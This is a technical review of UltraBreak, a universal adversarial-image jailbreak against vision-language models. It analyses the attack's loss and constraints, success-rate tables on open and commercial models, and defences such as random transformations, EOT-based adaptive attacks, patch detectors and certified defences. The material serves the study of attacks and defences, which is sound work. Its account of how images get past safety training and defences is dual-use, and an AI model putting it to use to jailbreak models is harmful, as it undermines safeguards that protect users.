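An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the target word "dog" has the embedding (1, 0), "puppy" has (0.8, 0.6) and "bridge" has (0, 1). The table shows the probability the model gives each word when it sees each of two images.

| Image | "dog" | "puppy" | "bridge" | Exact-word loss | Meaning-based loss |
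|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.17 |

The exact-word loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "dog", so it is lower for image A, even though that image usually leads to "bridge". The meaning-based loss is lower for image B, which nearly always leads to a word for a dog.

In UltraBreak, the target e at each position is a weighted blend of the embeddings of the next intended word and later ones, with more weight on those closest to what the model is about to produce. The model can then express the intended meaning in a slightly different order. If the blend is too broad, the optimiser drifts towards words that are easy to produce but unrelated to the request.

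Cui and colleagues plotted the loss around partly optimised images to see whether the meaning-based loss makes the search easier. The exact-word loss gave a jagged surface with many scattered low points, while the meaning-based loss gave a smoother surface with its low points closer together. The plots show only two random directions in a space with far more dimensions, so the success rates are better evidence.

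### Removing the constraints and the loss

Besides the image, the attack adds text to each request to push the model to comply. Cui and colleagues removed the image, the constraints and the meaning-based loss in turn. A separate language model judged whether each response fulfilled the harmful request. The table gives the ASR on the surrogate and the mean ASR across four unseen models for two sets of harmful requests, SafeBench and AdvBench.

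| Version | SafeBench, surrogate | SafeBench, unseen | AdvBench, surrogate | AdvBench, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 15.87% | 40.79% | 10.19% | 25.48% |
| Image without constraints | 89.84% | 51.99% | 63.27% | 29.86% |
| Constraints with exact-word loss | 72.38% | 55.80% | 57.69% | 40.15% |
| Complete attack | 81.59% | 71.83% | 72.69% | 57.64% |

On SafeBench, the constraints lowered the figure for the surrogate by about 8 points and raised the figure for the unseen models by about 20, as the overfitting account predicts. On AdvBench, however, both figures rose, by about 9 points on the surrogate and 28 on the unseen models.

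The training requests may explain why. They came from SafeBench, so the new requests in the SafeBench test resemble them, while AdvBench is a different collection. An image trained without constraints may have overfit to the style of the SafeBench requests as well as to the surrogate. If so, constraints would help with new requests even on the surrogate. This is consistent with the algebra in the first section, which only rules out a gain on the conditions used to build the pattern. Cui and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could by training on AdvBench and checking whether the results reverse.

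With the constraints in place, the looser loss added 9 points on the surrogate and 16 on unseen models for SafeBench, and 15 and 17 points for AdvBench. The table omits a version with neither the constraints nor the looser loss, so it can't show whether the gain from using both is larger than the sum of their separate gains.

Cui and colleagues also tested the meaning-based loss without the adaptive weights on later words. The mean success rate on unseen models fell to 57.54% on SafeBench. I would disregard the corresponding AdvBench mean, because two of the four figures used to calculate it match the SafeBench figures to two decimal places. Both correspond to a whole number of successes out of SafeBench's 315 requests but not out of AdvBench's 500, so they were probably copied by mistake.

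UMK, an older attack that optimises an image together with some text, overfits badly to its surrogate model. On SafeBench, its success rate was 97.78% on the surrogate but averaged only 20.00% on five unseen models, about half the 40.57% that the same requests achieved without an attack.

### How much does the image add?

Schaeffer and colleagues had already criticised Niu and colleagues' earlier claim of transfer for lacking a baseline. Niu and colleagues counted a response as a success if it didn't begin with one of a list of refusals, so even nonsense could count. They also didn't report how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the target models a request from that paper with no image, it gave almost the same response that Niu and colleagues had presented as a success.

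Cui and colleagues also tested the unseen models without the image. Text alone succeeded on 40.79% of SafeBench requests. They report 25.48% for AdvBench, although the four underlying results average 26.01%. The image therefore accounts for only about 31 or 32 points of the ASR.

The gain also varies widely across the unseen models, as the next table shows. "Plain request" means the original request with no attack, while "text alone" apparently includes the added wording.

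| Benchmark and model | Plain request | Text alone | Image without constraints | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 51.11% | 49.21% | 72.70% |
| SafeBench, Qwen2.5-VL | 14.29% | 12.38% | 27.30% | 60.32% |
| SafeBench, LLaVA-1.6 | 80.32% | 92.06% | 83.81% | 88.25% |
| SafeBench, GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 7.62% | 47.62% | 66.03% |
| AdvBench, Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 27.69% | 71.92% |
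| AdvBench, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00% | 0.38% | 2.31% | 35.77% |
| AdvBench, LLaVA-1.6 | 21.35% | 91.15% | 80.00% | 92.88% |
| AdvBench, GLM-4.1V | 2.12% | 2.12% | 9.42% | 30.00% |

LLaVA is a poor test of the image's effect. On SafeBench, it complied slightly more often without the image than with it. On AdvBench, text alone raised its compliance rate from 21% to 91%, and the image added less than 2 points. Cui and colleagues attribute LLaVA's high rates to the weak safety training of its language model.

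Leaving LLaVA out, however, strengthens the case for the constraints, because LLaVA raises the overall rates but narrows the gap between the versions with and without them. For the other three models, adding the constraints raises the mean rate from 41.4% to 66.4% on SafeBench and from 13.1% to 45.9% on AdvBench. Text alone averages 23.7% and 4.3% on the same models.

The choice of baseline matters for GLM-4.1V. The model complied with 46% of the plain SafeBench requests but only 8% of the text-only ones, so the added wording seems to have reduced compliance. The complete attack gains 58 percentage points over text alone but only 20 over the plain request. An attacker would care about the smaller gain, since they could always send the plain request instead.

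The text-only test is an incomplete control, because a VLM may respond differently when given any image. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each optimised image with the unoptimised image it started from. Doing the same here, with the added wording unchanged, would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of including an image. The comparison between images with and without constraints doesn't have this problem, because both versions include an image.

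In that comparison, the image without constraints beat text alone on AdvBench by only about 4 points on average, which is close to the little or no transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found. The studies used different models, requests and judges, so this isn't a replication. Running UltraBreak on a one-stage Prismatic model and trying the resulting image on its two-stage counterpart would directly test whether constraints overcome the earlier failure to transfer.

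### The share that belongs to total variation

The main test removes the random transformations, the pixel limit and the TV penalty together. Only the TV penalty has its own test, which is in the appendix and covers SafeBench and two of the unseen models. The final attack uses the medium TV weight.

| TV weight | Qwen-VL-Chat | GLM-4.1V | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.27% | 70.48% | 65.88% |
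| Low | 77.78% | 66.98% | 72.38% |
| Medium | 72.70% | 66.03% | 69.37% |
| High | 65.40% | 60.95% | 63.18% |

As the TV penalty increases, the mean across the two models rises and then falls, as in Woo and Lee's sweep, but this pattern comes entirely from Qwen-VL-Chat. On GLM-4.1V, the attack was strongest with no penalty and got weaker with every increase. Cui and colleagues take the mean as support for the idea that TV reduces overfitting and so improves transfer, but their GLM-4.1V results are evidence against this.

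The two tests together give a rough estimate of how much each constraint contributes. On these two models, the image without constraints averaged 48.4%. The transformations and the pixel limit raised that to 65.9%, and adding TV at the medium weight raised it to 69.4%. TV therefore accounts for about 3.5 of the 21 points gained, or one sixth. At the low weight, it would contribute 6.5 points.

Even these few points are uncertain, because each setting rests on a single optimised image and a second run could give a different result. When Cui and colleagues changed an incidental phrase in the added wording, the ASR on GLM-4.1V varied by 6 points, between 66.03% and 72.06%. They call this no significant effect, and by the same standard the average effect of TV at the medium weight isn't significant either. They also chose that weight partly because it gave similar results across models, so models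 used as unseen targets influenced the design. The influence is probably small, because the low weight would have given a higher mean.

The evidence therefore favours the transformations or the pixel limit as the cause, but doesn't show which. Earlier results make the transformations more likely, since UnivIntruder almost stopped working on ImageNet without them. In a quite different test, Yuan and Zhang also found that transformations mattered far more than TV.

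The finished images suggest how the transformations might help. Without constraints, the image looks like noise. Random transformations produce shapes that resemble text, and TV makes them smoother and clearer. Cui and colleagues argue that VLMs from different developers learn to read text in pictures, so they respond similarly to such shapes. X-Transfer's perturbations also contained text-like fragments, though it used neither constraint. One could test the argument by comparing models that read text well with models that don't, or by scrambling the letter-like shapes while keeping the image equally smooth.

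### Small commercial models and larger ones

Cui and colleagues also tried the attack on three commercial models, after removing the most harmful requests from their set.

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |
| GPT-5 | 24.00% | 26.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.00% | 20.00% |

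The first three are small, inexpensive versions of their developers' models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024. The average for these three rose from 20.00% to 32.26%. Judging from the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests, so the gain on each is only five to seven requests. No single gain is clearly beyond chance, but all three rates rose. UMK, the attack that transferred badly to open models, reached 37.78% on GPT-4.1-nano, almost the same as UltraBreak.

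The last two rows come from a separate test on larger models, both released in 2025 and since succeeded by newer ones. If that test also used about 50 requests, there was one more success with the attack than without it on GPT-5, and five fewer on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures show no clear transfer, although Cui and colleagues describe them as "limited transferability". Some of the successes without an attack may be due to the milder requests rather than weak safety training.

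Cui and colleagues blame the difference in size, because their surrogate is at least ten times smaller than these models. In a separate experiment with open models from the Qwen family, images generally transferred better when the surrogate was larger or the target was smaller. The researchers therefore expect that images made with a larger surrogate could transfer to larger targets. But the surrogates in that experiment had only 2 and 7 billion parameters and the largest target had 32 billion, so the prediction goes well beyond the data. Commercial models also differ from the surrogate in their safety training, image encoders and any filters around them. Testing large open models with known training would help separate these causes from size.

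## Random transformations and smoothing as defences

Cui and colleagues added no defence to the VLMs in their main tests of UltraBreak. An obvious defence is to crop, resize or smooth every picture before the model receives it, since these changes stop most adversarial images from working. Two groups proposed such defences for image classifiers in late 2017, a few months after Athalye and Sutskever described expectation over transformation (EOT).

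### Cleaning the picture before classification

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tests five ways of cleaning a picture. The cropping defence takes 30 random crops, enlarges each one and averages the network's predictions for them. One simpler defence reduces the number of colours, and another applies JPEG compression. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small pieces of clean photographs.

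The fifth defence uses total variation (TV). It picks about half of the pixels at random and looks for a smooth picture z that roughly agrees with the received picture x at those pixels:

$$\min_z\; \|m\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The mask m is 1 at the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attacker's TV penalty keeps the pattern smooth during optimisation, while this defence smooths it afterwards.

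The two 4 by 4 images from the first section show what the defence removes. Suppose it uses all the pixels, squares the error, sets λ to 0.5, and can change an image only by reducing its contrast to a share c of the original. The error is then 4(1 − c)², and the penalty is 0.5c times the image's TV. The value of c that minimises their sum leaves the image with one edge at 81% of its original contrast and the checkerboard at only 20%. A pattern optimised with a TV penalty is more like the one-edge image than the checkerboard, so the defence should remove less of it. Guo and colleagues didn't test such a pattern. All four of their attacks made a separate perturbation for each picture, with no smoothness penalty.

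The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks retrained on transformed pictures. The attacker had the retrained network's parameters but didn't know about the transformation.

| Attack | Cropping | TV minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| One-step | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Basic iterative | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
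| Carlini–Wagner | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean pictures correctly, so cropping and TV minimisation each lower that accuracy by about 10 points. Wiyatno and colleagues note that TV minimisation is also slow because it solves a new optimisation problem for every picture.

Guo and colleagues thought randomness was particularly important because an attacker who can't predict the random choices needs a perturbation that works for the whole distribution of pictures the defence might produce. They argued that this is harder than fooling the network on one picture, citing the work on universal perturbations.

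The other defence, from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), relies on randomness alone. It resizes and pads each picture at random, much as their 2019 attack on unseen networks does, and can turn one picture into 12,528 different versions. It needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. Inception v3 classified every clean picture in the set correctly without the defence, and 97.3% of them with it.

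Tiny changes to an image were often enough to defeat an attack. In one test, enlarging adversarial images from 330 to 331 pixels raised Inception v3's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. Xie and colleagues also combined the defence with a network trained on adversarial images and entered it in a 2017 competition, where they came second out of 107 teams.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" says that an attacker could try to fool the network on all 12,528 resized and padded versions of an image at once, but calls this "computationally impossible". Its strongest attacks used 21 fixed versions instead.

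### Averaging over the randomness

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defence with EOT, drawing random versions of the image at each step. The table compares their result on Inception v3 with those of Xie and colleagues.

| Versions used to build the attack | Accuracy, Carlini–Wagner attack | Accuracy, strongest attack tried |
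|---|---|---|
| Original picture only | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One fixed version | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 fixed versions | 62.9% | 32.8% |
| Random draws (EOT) | Not tested | 0.0% |

In the last row, an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random versions of a picture. Every picture also received the label the attacker had chosen. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the earlier attack had overfit to its 21 versions, just as the attack on the tabby cat had overfit to five zoom levels. The attacker needs only a few draws per step to estimate the average over 12,528 versions.

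Cropping fell to EOT in the same way. JPEG compression and TV minimisation posed a further problem, because they don't give the attacker a usable gradient. If g is the cleaning step, however, g(x) looks much like x. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the defence normally, but treated it as if it changed nothing when they passed the gradient back:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

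TV minimisation and quilting are also random, so the attack on them combined this approximation with EOT. The accuracy of the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues considered.

The results aren't entirely comparable, because Guo and colleagues had measured robustness against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, while the new attacker did. But they had also argued that their defences would be hard to attack even with that knowledge. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

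If an attacker optimises a pattern over the defender's own distribution of random transformations, EOT minimises exactly the average loss against the defended classifier. The pattern can then survive the defence because it was trained under the same transformations.

The defender can force the attacker to use a larger perturbation by drawing transformations from a wider distribution, but the classifier must still recognise ordinary pictures. Any transformation that leaves a dog recognisable must preserve some of the features the network uses to recognise dogs, and an adversarial pattern can be built from such features. Xie and colleagues' defence used mild transformations, so it barely affected clean pictures, but one perturbation could easily work under all of them.

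These tests show that EOT defeats random cleaning when the attacker has the network's parameters and builds a new perturbation for each picture. They don't include universal perturbations or patterns with a TV penalty. Bagley and colleagues argue that defences which clean the input force adversarial patterns to be coarse and smooth. Smoothness would then help the attacker here, but the 2018 results don't measure how much.

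Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven depended on making gradients hard to use, and new attacks fully defeated six of those. Athalye and colleagues recommended that researchers test every defence with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### Can a defender find the pattern?

The constraints might still help the defender by making patches easier to detect. Patches that work in many conditions tend to be large and visible, with regular structure, so a program might find and remove them before the picture reaches the model.

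Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this idea in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, and applied them to pictures of people. Their general objective for these patches combines transformations with a TV term, so the benchmark covers the kind of constrained pattern discussed here, but its main results don't compare patches with and without TV.

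The table gives the average precision for people, averaged over the 11 detectors, for several defences used to try to remove patches meant to hide people. Without a defence, the average precision was 30.74%. The last column describes the results under adaptive attacks.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average precision | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Differences from clean images, using a generative model | 76.53% | More affected than DIFFender |
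| PAD | Segmentation based on differences in meaning | 76.12% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained to find patches | 75.94% | Affected |
| LGS | Sharp differences between neighbouring pixels | 71.58% | Easier to bypass with smoother patches |
| SAC | A trained segmentation network | 60.88% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | High entropy, meaning unpredictable pixel values | 58.85% | Relatively robust |
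| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.71% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model | 56.23% | Less affected than NutNet |

LGS is the most direct test of smoothness because it relies on patches being rougher than ordinary pictures. A TV penalty should therefore make a patch harder to detect, but LGS still more than doubled the average precision on the standard patches, which suggests that the usual amount of smoothing leaves them rough enough to find. Patches got past LGS more easily when the attacker added patch smoothness to the loss to defeat it, though earlier tests of the TV weight suggest that too much smoothness would weaken the patch.

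Jedi and Zmask rely on properties that are harder for an attacker to avoid. Zheng and colleagues explain that suppressing these properties makes the patch less effective, which supports the idea that a strong patch must be detectable in some way. This helps the defender only a little, because Jedi and Zmask were among the weakest defences to begin with.

PAD and DIFFender may be less robust than they appear. Zheng and colleagues attribute the defences' strength to PAD's complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. Researchers gave much the same reasons for trusting TV minimisation and random resizing before the 2018 attacks. A convincing test would average over DIFFender's randomness and use an approximate gradient for PAD.

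PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet. It did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches because it often mistook people for patches.

### Large patches and natural ones

Defences found larger patches more accurately, but the detector then did worse at finding the person. One likely reason is that removing a large patch also leaves less of the person visible. Locating patches accurately didn't guarantee good protection. NAPGuard located them most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, gave the best overall protection.

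Some attackers constrain a patch to look natural, for example like a dog or a cartoon. The table compares two kinds of natural-looking patch with AdvPatch, the method of Thys and colleagues, by average precision in detecting people.

| Patch | No defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89% | 68.36% | 74.36% | 72.32% |
| GNAP | 73.48% | 83.15% | 81.26% | 80.50% |
| DM-NAP | 71.23% | 84.59% | 74.01% | 81.32% |

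Zheng and colleagues say the defences fail against natural patches, because they raise average precision much less than they do against AdvPatch. The gain is small partly because natural patches are weak attacks. Even without a defence, the detectors did about as well on them as on AdvPatch with the best defence. Making a patch look natural helps conceal it but removes most of the attack's strength.

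However, the patches are hard to find. The overlap between the area NAPGuard marked and the actual patch was 65.18% for AdvPatch but only 10.59% for GNAP. Researchers had often blamed this on natural patches having less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural and ordinary patches. They concluded that the difficulty depends on how much a patch differs from those a defence was trained on.

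A defence can overfit to the patches its developers collected, much as a patch can overfit to one detector. After retraining on a larger collection of patches, NAPGuard's result on DM-NAP rose from 71.37% to 85.71%. On AdvCloak, a kind of patch missing from the retraining data, SAC improved from 4.17% to 71.29%, but another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

### Training the vision encoder to resist

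Removing patches is no help against a faint perturbation that covers the whole picture. For these, the usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed pictures until it labels them correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\right]$$

This defence was one of two in the 2018 study that didn't rely on hiding gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that it had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's small photographs, with a max-norm limit of 0.031.

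The inner maximum covers every perturbation within the limit ε, including smooth ones and ones that work on many pictures. If training handles the worst perturbation for a picture, a universal or TV-constrained perturbation within the same limit can't do more damage. Real training only approximates the maximum, so this is expected but not guaranteed. The argument also doesn't apply to patches or to UltraBreak's image, whose pixels can change by much more than ε.

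For VLMs, researchers mostly apply adversarial training to CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) identifies TeCoA as the first such method. TeCoA trains the image encoder to keep perturbed pictures close to the text embeddings of their correct labels, and later versions add guidance from the original CLIP model or from its attention. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to CLIP's text encoder, which helps against altered text but not altered pictures, and keeps the performance of the robust image encoders.

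The robust image encoders tend to do worse than ordinary ones on unattacked images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested them on natural variation in classification, segmentation and visual question answering, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Training is also expensive, and Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, warns that the resulting robustness may not extend to all attacks.

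Other defences leave the model unchanged. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) paraphrases the user's question, splits it into simpler questions and combines the answers. The paper reports consistent gains against various image perturbations, with competitive accuracy on clean pictures. Those gains don't show that the method works against images optimised to be universal across prompts. Paraphrasing is a transformation of the prompt, so an image trained on many prompts may survive it for the same reason that an image trained on many crops survives cropping. CroPA, which alters the prompts during optimisation, would be a good adaptive test.

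Constrained universal perturbations for vision-language models would be another useful test. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one with a wavelet limit on its texture, meant to work across pictures and tasks. Defences tuned to remove pixel-level noise could look much better than they are if researchers never test them on such patterns.

### Guarantees that ignore the pattern

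Certified defences prove that the model's answer is correct for every attack of a certain kind, so they don't need to predict what the attacker will do. For patches, the proof usually covers any patch of a given size, whatever it looks like, so an attacker can't get round it by using a total variation penalty or random transformations to make the patch.

PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a patch up to a given size appears, at least one mask covers it completely. It classifies the picture with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each masked picture that gave a minority answer and classifies it again with every mask added. If all the new answers for one of these pictures match its minority answer, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

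Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch, one mask, M, covers it completely, so the picture masked with M gets the right label whatever second mask is added. If a different first mask leaves the picture with a wrong label, adding M corrects it, so the second-round predictions never all agree on a wrong label. The final answer is therefore right for any patch that one of the masks can cover completely.

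The condition is hard to meet when a small detail decides the label, as it often does on road signs. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs correctly with normally trained classifiers, because a single mask can hide the symbol in the middle. They retrained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of masks, placed most often over the centre, which raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%.

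The retrained ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of signs correctly, compared with 74.6% before retraining, when attacked with patches optimised for each picture separately rather than universal patches. The proof for the certified 60.0% of signs covers both kinds, as long as the patch fits under a mask. The other signs have no such protection, so a different kind of patch could change the result for them.

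The proof above starts from a clean picture with a known label, but a system in use may receive a picture that already has a patch on it. *MRCert* (2026) presents what it calls the first masking-based defence to certify recovery in that situation. *CertMask* (2025) instead addresses computation, with a set of masks for which the amount needed for certification grows only linearly.

For object detectors, certified defences currently protect less well on average than the best uncertified ones. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds on the detector YOLOv3 with patches from T-SEA, one of the benchmark's attacks. With one patch, average precision was 32.20% without a defence, 68.50% with the certified defence DetectorGuard, 69.16% with ObjectSeeker, also certified, and 87.42% with NutNet, which is uncertified. But the attack wasn't designed to defeat NutNet. DetectorGuard barely reduces performance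 on clean pictures, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

None of these proofs covers a perturbation spread over the whole picture, and they are also harder to obtain for large patches. Fendley and colleagues' patches quickly weakened once their sides were shorter than 30% of the picture's. A mask that covers a patch of that size hides at least 9% of the picture. Two such masks can hide 18% or more, and the classifier has to recognise the picture from what is left.
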